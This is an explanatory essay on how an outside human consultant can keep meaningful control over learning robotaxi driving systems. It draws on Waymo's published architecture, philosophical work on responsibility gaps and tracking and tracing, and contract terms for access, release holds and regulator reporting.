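# Can an AI consultant keep meaningful control over a driving system that learns?

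## The driving system and the points where people can act on it

A driving system is the hardware and software that steer, brake and accelerate a car. Developers now build much of that software out of neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts by working through examples. Some driving systems assist a person who stays responsible for the car. Others carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and the companies that sell these rides call the cars robotaxis.

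Robotaxis have become an ordinary business in some cities. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Dimauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, according to state regulator data cited in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Apollo Go, run by the Chinese company Baidu, had driven more than 390 million kilometres by 31 October, according to a Chinese business article, 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026).

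### The consultant and the client

An AI consultant is a human specialist from outside the company's chain of command, whom a client hires to help build, assess or supervise a driving system. The term does not cover AI programs that give advice.

The client may be a developer, which writes and trains the software and wants someone to examine its training data, design tests or look for flaws in its safety argument. It may be a robotaxi operator, which runs the cars and has to judge each new version of software it may not have written. (Waymo is both.) Or it may be a public authority that grants permits and investigates crashes.

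Missy Cummings, for example, was a specialist who worked for an authority. She became senior safety advisor to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in late 2021, with a doctorate on the design of joint human-automated systems and 20 years of work on unmanned vehicles. She wrote afterwards in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that federal and state transport departments had too few people who understood the technology, and that industry strongly influenced the discussion despite its obvious conflict of interest. An authority in that position depends heavily on its specialist, who may still have no power to order anything.

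### From sensor data to steering

Waymo has published enough about its driving system to trace how it works from end to end. The car carries cameras, lidar and radar. Camera images let the software read signs and the colour of traffic lights. Lidar measures distance from reflected laser pulses to build a three-dimensional outline of the surroundings. Radar measures speed and keeps working in the rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view.

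According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a first network merges these streams over time and produces two kinds of output. One is a description that a person could read, with objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. The other is embeddings, long rows of numbers that hold information in whatever form proved useful during training and have no fixed meaning for a human reader. A slower network runs alongside the first for unusual scenes. It is a vision-language model, which links images to text, and Waymo trained it with Google's Gemini and then tuned it on driving data. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lanes beside it may be physically clear, but this model can still supply a signal that leads the car to turn around or take another route.

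A third component, the decoder, takes the output of both networks. It predicts how other road users will move and generates trajectories, which are planned paths with a time for each point. A separate validation layer in the car checks these trajectories. Control software then converts the trajectory into a steering angle and a brake or motor command, and the cycle repeats with new sensor data.

Waymo first trains large "teacher" models, which are too big to run in a vehicle in real time, and then trains smaller "student" models to imitate them. The student models run in the car, so a consultant can't evaluate the driving system by testing only the teachers.

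### Separate modules or one network

Older driving software had a more visible structure. According to Stilgoe's *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, engineers began with "if-then-else" rules and turned to machine learning as they realized how many situations the rules would have to cover. In the classic modular design, the learned parts form a chain. A perception module identifies what is around the car, a prediction module estimates where those things will go, and a planning module picks a path. Each module passes its result to the next in a format that engineers have fixed, such as a list of boxes with positions and speeds.

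End-to-end training removes the fixed hand-overs. A single network turns sensor data into a path, and training adjusts all parts of the network together to improve that path. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke presents EMMA, a research example from Waymo. EMMA takes camera images, a route command such as "turn left" and a text record of the car's own recent motion, and it outputs future waypoints.

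The hand-overs helped people find out what had gone wrong. In March 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, hit the back of an articulated bus. According to IEEE Spectrum, Cruise blamed a model that had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected lidar data showing where the rear actually was. An engineer can find such a fault far more easily if the software stores an explicit estimate of where the bus ends.

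Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said at a conference that Tesla used to work on modules because they were "so much easier to debug", as reported in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla switched to an end-to-end design anyway because, he said, "codifying human values was really difficult". A programmer who writes the planning rules by hand must put a number on, for instance, how much passenger discomfort to accept in order to give a cyclist more room. A network can learn such trade-offs from examples, but nobody can then look up the number. The developer Wayve also trains a single network for the whole task, and argues that it adapts more easily to new cities.

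Waymo rejects both a system of many small modules and a pure end-to-end network. The company wrote in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its many small modules became unmaintainable as the service grew, and that a pure end-to-end network risks failures nobody can explain. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, also warned about the risk of a pure end-to-end network in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying that even the best models hallucinate and a car has no refresh button.

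Waymo competes with the companies it is warning about, so its argument deserves some skepticism. The technical gap is also narrower than Waymo suggests. Waymo says it also trains its model end to end, passing the error signal back through all the components, but it keeps a readable description of objects and roads and a separate check on trajectories. For a consultant, what a design is called matters less than which intermediate results people can inspect and how much the trajectory depends on them. A correct list of objects is weaker evidence than it looks if the car's path also depends on embeddings that nobody can read.

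### Three things that people call learning

Let θ stand for all the adjustable numbers in the car's networks. Each version of the driving software has a fixed θ and fixed code around it. "Learning" can mean three different kinds of change to θ, with very different consequences for control.

**Training before release** finds an initial value of θ. At Waymo, much of this happens in a simulator, where the driving model receives rewards or penalties for its actions and an evaluation model, the Critic, grades the driving. Waymo (2026) reports billions of virtual miles. Somebody has to decide which behaviour to reward, and this is harder than it may seem.

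**Retraining on fleet data** replaces θ with a new value, in a data centre, after the cars have driven. According to Waymo, the Critic first flags poor driving in the fleet's records. Engineers' tools generate better alternatives for the same events, and these become training data. The simulator tests the result and the Critic checks the fixes. The new version goes to the cars only after the company's safety framework has confirmed "the absence of unreasonable risk".

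**Adaptation inside the car** would change θ while the car is driving. A fleet of 500 cars could then end up with 500 different values of θ, and the tests before release would have covered none of them.

Waymo's 2025 and 2026 accounts describe training before release and retraining on fleet data at length, but they describe no adaptation inside the car. The safety sign-off before each deployment would also make little sense if θ kept changing afterwards. Still, neither account expressly rules this out, and neither shows what other developers do. A consultant should get a written answer on whether θ can change after deployment, because the industry uses words like "learn" loosely. Waymo (2024) wrote that its models "can learn and improve" with every mile its cars drive, but in the process it has since described, data from those miles is logged and any benefit arrives with a later version,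 rather than in the car as it drives.

The car's behaviour can also change while θ stays fixed. Waymo updates its detailed maps continuously, and the driving software uses them as an input alongside the sensors. A map correction can therefore change how a car responds from one day to the next, even with the same software version installed. A consultant who reviews only new versions will miss such changes.

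A cautious client cannot keep using a good version indefinitely, because the driving system's assumptions go out of date as streets acquire new kinds of scooter, construction zones and traffic patterns. Cummings describes how a fleet's bus detection may no longer fit when the fleet moves to a city with different buses, a problem that engineers call model drift. Retraining can update the system's assumptions, but it risks introducing new faults.

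### Who drives, and where

Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5 on a scale maintained by the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, called driver assistance here, the system steers and controls speed, and a person in the driver's seat must supervise it at all times. At Level 3, that person may look away but has to take over on request. At Level 4, or driverless operation, nobody in the car has to take over as long as the car stays within set conditions. A Level 5 system would be able to drive anywhere a person could.

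Cummings points out that driver assistance and self-driving cars work on the same statistical principles. They differ in who must catch a mistake, which is the person behind the wheel in the first case and the system and the organisation that runs it in the second.

Developers disagree about whether a driver-assistance system can be improved until it drives alone. Waymo called this approach "a false summit" in August 2026, and holds that only a purpose-built system can get there safely. Tesla has taken this approach, and Bonk reported the same month in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) that the company's Austin cars appeared to be operating fully autonomously. The report suggests that the approach can produce cars that drive themselves, but it is not evidence of how safe they are.

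The "set conditions" of Level 4 are the operating domain, known in the trade as the operational design domain: the roads, speeds, weather and times in which the system is approved to drive. People set this boundary and move it often. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of service in five areas within a week in October 2026, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026). Earlier that year it had narrowed the domain by keeping its cars off freeways for more than two months, as Hubbard notes. An operator can do this without retraining anything, which makes it one of the quicker controls available.

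The area where a driving system is legally allowed to operate may differ from the area where it actually operates. In mid-August, California's regulator approved a Waymo expansion covering 18 counties, but the company said it would move into the new territory gradually. A consultant has to know which area a test result refers to.

Conditions can also change during a trip, such as when fog comes in, a sensor fails, or the software cannot make sense of what is in front of it. The car then performs a fallback manoeuvre, such as stopping or pulling over. Stopping is often safe, but that depends on where the car stops. In February 2023 a Waymo car stopped in a San Francisco street because a back door was not completely shut, and it held up the traffic behind it. On another occasion 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the remote operations centre and caused a large traffic jam.

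### Six places to intervene

The table lists, in chronological order, the points where people can act on the system, from long before a given moment on the road to well after it.

| Point of action | Who acts | When | What the action can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and training goal | The developer's engineers | Weeks or months before the drive | The situations the networks practise on, and the behaviour that scores well |
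| Release decision | Managers and safety staff, sometimes a regulator | Before a version reaches the cars | Whether the version drives at all, and in which operating domain |
| Automatic limits | Engineers, in advance | During the drive, with no person involved | Which trajectories the car may carry out |
| Driver takeover | The person in the driver's seat, in driver assistance only | Within seconds | The steering and speed of one car |
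| Remote assistance | Helpers at a distance | Seconds to minutes after a car requests help | The answer or suggested path that one car receives |
| Fleet correction and halt | The operator, the developer or an authority | Hours to months after a problem appears | The software, domain or permission of many cars at once |

Decisions made early in development, such as the choice of training data, affect every mile that every car drives, but engineers must make them before they know what the cars will encounter. A driver or remote helper can respond to the actual situation, but can change the course of only one car, and only if there is time. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) cites research in which drivers needed between two and 26 seconds to take over from the automation. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels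 176 feet in two seconds and about 2,300 feet in 26.

Such figures lead them to distinguish operational control, the ability to work the steering and brakes, from meaningful human control, which roughly means enough control that the system acts on the right human reasons and someone can fairly be held responsible for it. They do not require that person to be in the car, so a designer or an employee in a back-up control centre might qualify, as might a driver.

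Automatic limits are the hardest entry in the table to classify because people set them but no person acts when they take effect, and they may include learned parts. Waymo's validation layer, for example, checks each proposed path against physical constraints and traffic laws, but the company says the layer is AI-based and uses reinforcement learning, the same reward-and-penalty method that trains the driving model. A consultant should find out which parts of such a layer are hard limits and which are learned checks, because a learned check usually rejects a bad path but isn't guaranteed to.

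A fleet halt is the bluntest action on the list. In late March 2026, several Apollo Go cars stopped abnormally in Wuhan, and commercial service halted across the city. 虎嗅网 reports that parts of Wuhan gradually reopened after months of corrective work, and in November the company was still running road tests in one district to prepare for a phased return.

The consultant seldom takes any of these actions personally. Consultants usually advise on the training data, assess a version, write the conditions for a halt, or check that the remote helpers can do what the plan assumes.

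### An invented operator

The worked examples use an invented company that runs 500 driverless cars in a single city. Each car drives 50,000 miles a year, so the fleet drives 25 million. The company releases a new version of the driving software every six weeks. At the busiest time, 200 cars are on the road.

These figures are realistic. Herger, in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), cites Bloomberg's count of Waymo's fleet as more than 500 cars in Phoenix, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 1,200 in San Francisco. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. If the two California fleets had about 2,100 cars in total, each car drove at a rate of a little over 60,000 miles per year.

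With a release every six weeks, there are eight or nine a year, and each version drives about 2.9 million miles before the next one replaces it. Waymo's cars in California requested remote assistance 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. At that rate, the invented operator's helpers would handle about 122,500 requests a year, or 335 a day. The operator's cars would have about 150 collisions a year at Waymo's California rate of 6.0 per million miles, which includes any contact, however minor.

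The people who approve releases make eight or nine decisions a year, while the remote helpers make more than a hundred thousand. If a release introduces a fault that occurs once in a million miles, the fleet will encounter it about three times before the next release is due.

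## A test for meaningful control

A person can have a button to press and still have little control over a driving system. A remote helper may not understand why a car has stopped, and a manager who signs a release may not know what the new version does badly. A consultant therefore needs a way to tell whether the people assigned to control the system actually can. Philosophers have worked on this problem for two decades, starting with an argument that people lose all control over machines that learn.

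### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that people can't justly answer for what a learning machine does. His argument has five steps:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for something only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine passes control from the manufacturer to the operator, because it specifies how the machine will behave. If the machine behaves as specified, the operator answers for the result. If it doesn't, the manufacturer does.
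3. A learning machine has no such fixed specification. Its rules change while it is in use, and its makers cannot read what a neural network has stored.
4. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what the machine will do, so neither has enough control over it.
5. It would therefore be unjust to hold either of them responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift's parameters have changed since delivery. For Matthias, a proof that waiting times will approach the optimum in the long run doesn't help, because a statistical fact about lifts can't rule out a particular error. He did not want to ban such machines, because he thought society could no longer do without them. He thought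 morality and law would have to adapt.

Part of this argument depends on learning during use, which Waymo's published accounts do not describe. A developer who fixes θ before testing cannot use the lift manufacturer's excuse, because the software in the crash is the same software the developer tested. The network is still opaque, however, because nobody can tell from θ how a car will respond to a scene it has never encountered, and engineers can only probe the network with test inputs, as Matthias pointed out.

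The invented operator may know that a version makes a certain error about once in a million miles without knowing where the three errors before the next release will happen. Matthias thinks this ignorance is enough to remove responsibility for each error. It seems more natural to hold the operator responsible for choosing to run a version with that error rate. Matthias comes close to this view in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats that as a separate point.

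### From weapons to cars

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Article 36, a campaign group, demanded that humans remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and morally responsible for them. The principle won wide support, but nobody had defined it well enough for an engineer to build a system that met it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply a definition that would also cover self-driving cars.

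Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject two positions from the weapons debate. The first is that a person should decide on every attack shortly before it happens. They object that someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on has no meaningful control, while someone far away who acted much earlier may have it. The second is that a commander who follows NATO's targeting procedures before launch has done enough. They object that following a procedure gives a commander no control over a weapon whose abilities the commander doesn't understand. A consultant will meet both positions in the car business, where some clients will point to a stop button and others to a signed release form.

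Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Matthias that responsibility needs control, but not that control requires someone to predict or steer each act. They base their own account of control on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who asked how people can be responsible for their actions even if every action has earlier causes. Fischer and Ravizza set two conditions. First, the process by which a person decides must respond to reasons, so that in a wide enough range of circumstances, a strong reason to act differently would lead the person to do so. An agoraphobic man who knows he ought to go out and help someone in the street, but can't, fails this condition. Second, the process must be the person's own, which excludes brainwashing. This condition doesn't excuse someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, because that person chose to rely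 on the coin.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the process through which people act, so they can apply the same two requirements to the people and the machine together.

### Tracking and tracing

The first demand is tracking: the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven spell this out with an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which concerns what would happen if the facts were different. Let R be a reason, such as a child about to cross, and let A be the act it calls for, such as braking. Adapted to driving, the car tracks R if two statements hold across a wide range of situations:

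- If R were present, the car would do A.
- If R were absent, and nothing else called for A, the car would not do A.

A good record on the road does not establish this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without error. It relied on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The relevant people may be lawmakers or officials as well as designers, and control doesn't have to come entirely from the software. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control if the road keeps it away from them.

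The second demand is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. The name comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who may be unable to act responsibly at the moment of the crash but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

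The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group has only one kind of understanding, so tracing fails. The same could easily happen with the engineers and release managers of a robotaxi company.

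A system can meet both conditions and still be used to do wrong. On this account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is why the commander is guilty. An operator that deliberately lets its cars block bus lanes is also in control of them. A consultant should report separately on whether the operator's goals are acceptable.

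### Near and distant reasons

Tracking leaves open whose reasons count. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) orders reasons by how closely they bear on what the machine does. Intentions to brake or steer left are the closest, followed by plans, such as driving home, and then by laws and the values of a society. More distant reasons are usually more complex, and they affect the car's behaviour through closer ones.

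Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a 2016 crash in which a Tesla using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, drove into a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. The car would have braked if he had pressed the pedal, so it responded to his near reasons. It did not respond to his more distant wish to arrive safely, because it did not detect the lorry or slow to a stop when he failed to react to its warnings. They conclude that more automation can mean more human control, provided it makes the car respond better to the reasons that matter.

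They also offer two rules for conflicts. The car ignores any near reason that conflicts with a more distant one, and it responds to the nearest of the reasons that remain. In their example, Lucy is driving home manually in fog, and her car swerves around a wreck she hasn't seen, because her plan to get home safely outranks her intention to drive straight on. John comes to the same wreck and wants to leave. His car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to help, because the duty to rescue outranks his plan to go home.

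Mecacci and Santoni de Sio present this as one possible policy, and note that another might give more weight to the driver's freedom. A deeper difficulty is that distance on the scale reflects how general and remote a reason is, not how much it matters. A robotaxi operator's plan to keep trips short is more distant than a passenger's wish to stop at once because she feels sick, so under the two rules the car would drive on. The scale helps a consultant list the reasons and the people behind them, but someone with authority still has to rank the reasons.

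Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a partial answer to the question of whom the car should follow when passenger, operator and city disagree. They argue that an automated car should always follow the traffic rules set by public authorities and sometimes the unwritten conventions that protect other road users, but possibly not an individual driver's peculiar reading of them. A workable ranking for a robotaxi follows from this. The city decides how the car treats people outside it, the passenger chooses the destination and may end the trip, and the operator decides the rest. This ranking is weakest where law and convention conflict, for instance where the law forbids crossing a solid line but human drivers routinely cross it to give a cyclist room.

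### Four properties to design for

Tracking and tracing are still far from an engineering specification. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties that a design team can work on.

The first is a "moral operational design domain". An ordinary operating domain describes where the car can drive, and this one adds where and how it ought to. The relevant values include safety, shorter journeys and independence for older people, and these can conflict. An operator might, for example, keep its cars out of a street at the end of the school day even though they are technically able to drive there.

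The people and the machine also need compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. A car becomes dangerous if the driver thinks the automation is in charge when the software is in a mode that leaves the driver in charge. Designers must decide how much the software should represent. It may need only a pedestrian's position and path, or it may also need the person's height and age.

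The third property concerns the balance between what people answer for and what they can do. It can be written as an inequality:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

If a car warns its driver only at the last second, the driver still has the authority to act but no longer has the ability. The inequality also applies to consultants. A consultant who may only advise can be held responsible for the quality of the advice, but not for a release that someone else approved.

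Finally, there should be explicit links between the machine's actions and human decisions. People who make a decision with moral consequences should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and an investigator should be able to start from any consequence and readily find the decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be more demanding than the original tracing condition. With a neural network, an investigator may be able to trace a consequence only to a choice of training data and a release decision, because no engineer wrote the rule that the car followed.

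### Control gaps and crowded responsibility

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, hold that responsibility gaps do not exist. They make the case at length in *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024), which defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which blame is fitting for what a machine did, yet no human can be blamed. They argue that this is incoherent, because if blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible.

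This argument works better against their definition than against Matthias, who thought that blaming anyone would be unjust and so need not say that blame is fitting. Two of their other points are stronger objections to his position. First, some harms are accidents, as when a careful, sober driver is blinded by the sun. Second, the person to blame may have acted long before the crash. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call such people enablers: the designers, engineers, manufacturers and regulators who make the machine's operation possible. They compare them to someone who sabotages a car that another person then crashes. They reject Matthias's final step because a lack of control at the moment of the crash does not clear people who had control earlier.

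Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is a control gap, which exists when an agent's causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. In their view, a car has a control gap if it exposes others to more risk than is morally acceptable for that kind of machine, and the acceptable level may be lower than for human drivers. The gap can exist for years before anyone is hurt. The enablers have a duty to close it, and they can try to make the machine a moral agent, give people meaningful control over it, build safety barriers around it, or restrict the conditions in which it operates. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks assume that today's machines are not moral agents, which leaves the other three options for cars.

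Their approach has practical advantages for a consultant, since an operator can estimate risk per mile far more easily than responsiveness to reasons, and the duty applies before the first crash. But someone still has to decide what level of risk is acceptable, and a car that rarely crashes can still fail to respond to reasons unrelated to injury. The vocabulary is still changing. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes splitting the concept of a responsibility gap into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

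A different worry is that too many people are responsible. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) lists the parties who may share responsibility for one automated car: its driver, the manufacturer, a software company, a machine-learning supplier, other drivers whose data the system uses, and agencies for standards, traffic and licensing. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and bureaucracies and corporations had it long before machine learning.

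The two diagnoses are compatible. Dozens of people may have contributed to a crash, yet few or none of them may be to blame because they have reasonable excuses. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci conclude that AI creates new versions of an old problem. They also warn against looking only at blame. Engineers may be unable to explain the system's behaviour to one another, officials may be unable to explain their decisions to the public, and people in the chain may not see preventing harm as their job. A court can award compensation without fixing any of these problems.

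### Whether anyone can measure it

A team of philosophers, psychologists and engineers at Delft University of Technology tried to turn both conditions into scores. In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) describe a tracing score with four parts: whether anyone exerts operational control, whether a human is involved, whether that person understands the system, and whether they understand their moral responsibility for it. Raters score every person from 0 to 5 on each part. The highest score on each part counts, and the lowest of those four is the final result. In a trial on a car that a human or the automation could drive, the parts scored 5, 4, 2 and 2, so the result was 2 out of 5.

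This method has a flaw. Take two employees of the invented operator, and assume that the first two parts score 5.

| Person | Understands what the version can do | Understands that they answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Lead engineer | 5 | 1 |
| Release manager | 1 | 5 |

The highest score in each column is 5, so the operator gets full marks even though nobody there has both kinds of understanding. Tracing is supposed to fail in exactly this case. A consultant should instead take the lower of each person's two scores and then use the highest of those, which is 1.

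Tracking is harder to score. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report a modelling exercise in which a highly automated car gradually learned to overtake a cyclist. The human reasons it was meant to track were safety and timely arrival. The modellers left out influences they couldn't put into equations, such as how a society's values affect the amount of danger it accepts. Most of the Delft applications were desk studies and simulations, though the group has also begun to study drivers.

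Engineers can make a narrower measurement once someone has named a reason. They can build pairs of simulated scenes that are identical except that only one contains the reason. Let h be the share of scenes with the reason in which the car responds correctly, and f the share of scenes without it in which the car responds the same way. The difference h − f is 1 if the car tracks the reason perfectly. When braking is the correct response, a car that brakes in every scene scores 0, because h and f are both 1. The test measures how well a car tracks the reasons on a list, but it cannot show that the list is complete.

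### Questions for the consultant

A consultant can boil this theory down to eight questions about a particular version and operating domain:

1. Has someone with authority written down whose reasons the car must respond to, and which prevail in a conflict?
2. Has the developer tested each of those reasons with paired scenes, and did the version reach a threshold set beforehand?
3. If the car meets a situation that nobody listed, is there a default response that someone chose in advance?
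4. Is there one named person who knows what this version does badly and accepts that they answer for it?
5. Does that person have the power, information and time to change or stop it?
6. Do passengers, remote helpers and police know what the car will and won't do?
7. Can an investigator get from any action of the car to the human decisions behind it?
8. Has someone set an acceptable level of risk, and is there evidence that the fleet stays below it?

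Control comes in degrees, which a yes or no answer can't show. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio prefer to treat tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can meet to a greater or lesser extent. This test still uses yes or no answers because the client has to decide whether to run the cars, and "mostly" is too easy an answer. In each case, the consultant should ask for a document, a test result or a name, and record a no if the client can't produce one.

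### The funeral procession

Suppose the law in the invented operator's city lets a funeral procession cross a junction as if it were one vehicle, even after its light has turned red, and no engineer thought of this rule. One of the operator's cars has a green light when a hearse crosses in front of it, followed by 20 cars with their headlights on. The software detects every vehicle correctly. The car waits for a safe gap behind the ninth car and drives through the procession without touching anyone, which pleases its passenger, who has a train to catch.

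This will not show up in the crash statistics, so an operator that watches only its collision rate would miss it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could still call it a control gap, since they count ethical violations as well as physical harm among its results. Tracking clearly failed, because the car responded to vehicles and the gaps between them but not to the fact that these vehicles belonged together.

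The reasons are easy to rank here because the law and respect for mourners outweigh the passenger's train and the operator's schedule. Ranking them would be harder if the passenger were having a heart attack. A rule that always prefers the more distant reason would keep the car waiting, which few people would want. The operator and the city should agree on such exceptions in writing before a car meets one.

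Tracing requires someone who understood that the version could not recognise right-of-way customs missing from its training and code, and who accepted responsibility for running it anyway. Nobody needs to have foreseen a funeral. The operator could answer yes to the fourth question if the release manager had signed a statement acknowledging this limitation and accepting responsibility, but would have to answer no if the manager believed that the car could handle anything on the city's streets.

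Matthias's argument looks weak in this case. Nobody could have predicted this particular encounter, but encounters of this kind were easy to predict. If the city has five processions a day and one in 20 meets one of the operator's cars, there would be about 91 encounters a year, or one every four days, and about ten during the life of each version. A call to a funeral director or a traffic officer would have put processions on the list, so the engineers failed to foresee these encounters partly because they didn't ask.

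The operator could also fix the problem without training the car to recognise funerals. Funeral directors could send the operator their routes and times so that it can keep its cars off those streets. The car could also request remote assistance when a line of vehicles keeps crossing against a red light. Both remedies count towards tracking, because the system under test includes the people and arrangements around the car.

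Retraining takes longer, and it needs the paired test. Suppose a new version yields to the procession in 90 of 100 simulated scenes. In the matching scenes, the engineers replace the procession with a line of cars that also have their headlights on but have no right to run the red light. The car yields to the whole line in 85 of those, so the tracking score is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. The network has learned to respond to headlights, much as the image classifier responded to snow, and it would probably fail to yield to a procession with its headlights off.

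After the first complaint, nobody at the operator can call processions unforeseeable. If another car cuts through a procession a month later, the backward link should lead to whoever read the complaint and decided to change nothing.

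## Authority, information and responsibility to settle first

A consultant's advice affects a driving system only if someone with power over the system acts on it. A client can give the consultant bad answers to all eight questions and still send the cars out the next morning.

In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) distinguish direct control, such as a person's power to override a machine's decision, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the machine's performance. Consultants seldom act on the cars themselves, so they are left with indirect control, and even that depends on other people's decisions.

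Even an official adviser's authority can be unclear. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2021) reports broad support for letting a British minister decide whether a vehicle can safely drive itself, with advice from a specialist regulator. The two commissions left open how far the minister could depart from that advice. A hired consultant lacks a regulator's legal position, so the contract has to provide the access and powers the job needs.

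### Logs, training data and test results

Raw logs are the full recordings of what the cars sensed, planned and did. Developers usually offer something smaller, such as a set of clips that their own software has flagged as dangerous. If the invented operator's cars cut through all ten or so funeral processions they meet during a version's life, without hard braking or contact, a filter for dangerous events may flag none of them. A random sample is hardly better, since a sample of 1% of the version's miles has only about a one-in-ten chance of including any of those encounters. The consultant therefore needs the right to search all the logs. If someone else selected every clip in the consultant's report, the consultant lacks that right.

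Access to the training data matters because a scene the networks were trained on is a weak test. Without that access, the consultant may rate a version highly when it has only memorised the test scenes. Such a version usually does very well on the developer's scenes and noticeably worse on new ones the consultant writes.

The contract should also cover failed tests. Simulated traffic can vary from run to run, so a version with a one-in-five chance of passing a test has about a two-in-three chance of passing at least once in five runs. A team that forwards only the successful run misleads the consultant, even though it hasn't forged anything. Test reports with no failures and gaps in the numbering of test runs are both good reasons to ask questions.

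Some of this paperwork is already required in Britain's self-driving pilot scheme. According to Burges Salmon's *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme and automated passenger service pilot guidance*, operators must document the driving system's performance and limitations, their risk assessments, their remote supervision and their process for software updates. A consultant there can ask for each of these documents.

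### A say over release and a way to stop the cars

A consultant with no formal say over release may write an excellent report that arrives after the decision. Comparing the date of each report with the date the version reached the cars will show whether this happened.

An absolute veto makes an outsider the real release manager of a fleet they don't run, and it tempts the company's own managers to leave safety to the consultant. A hold is probably better. If the consultant objects to a version, it stays off the cars until a named executive overrules the objection in writing, with reasons. The company still makes the decision, and there is a record of who made it. The contract should also fix how many working days the consultant gets with the final version, because a hold is of little use to someone who receives the software the evening before release.

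If a consultant objects several times in a year and no release is delayed or changed, either the objections were weak or nobody is listening, and the consultant should find out which.

Faults also come to light after release. The operator's fleet drives about 68,500 miles a day. Suppose the consultant finds a fault in the logs that occurs once in 100,000 miles, and the warning takes two weeks to pass through the product team. The cars drive another 959,000 miles in that time, and the fault occurs nine or ten more times. The consultant needs the phone number of a duty manager who can stop all 500 cars, and a deadline for a reasoned answer, but doesn't need the power to stop the cars alone. Calling the number at 3 a.m. on a Sunday is an easy way to check that the arrangement works outside office hours.

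### The reporting line and the regulator

The product team is under pressure to ship on time, so it shouldn't be the only channel for bad news. Without anyone lying, "unsafe near schools" can become "further work needed in school zones" in the second draft, and an item on a list of future improvements by the time it reaches the board. The consultant should send the final report directly to the board or its safety committee, and someone outside the product team should decide the consultant's fee and any renewal. This arrangement isn't working if the directors can't say what the consultant's last objection was.

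A confidentiality clause may force a consultant who discovers that the client has misled a regulator to choose between breaking the contract and keeping quiet. British whistleblowing law protects workers, and a self-employed consultant may not count as one. The contract therefore needs an explicit exception that lets the consultant give safety information to a regulator without first getting the client's approval. A missing exception is the easiest gap to detect, because anyone can check the contract for it when it is signed.

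Regulators depend on such openness because they get much of their information from the companies they regulate. A company may leave out important facts, as Cruise did in its first report to federal regulators about a serious crash in October 2023.

### Three roles

How much a consultant can do with these terms depends on the job. Three roles are common.

| Role | What the consultant sees | What the consultant can influence | Main weakness |
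|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded engineer, working inside the development team | Almost everything, every day | Data, tests and design, before a version exists | Ends up checking work they helped to do |
| Independent assessor | Whatever the contract opens up, often late | The verdict, and the release if there is a hold | Arrives after the main design choices |
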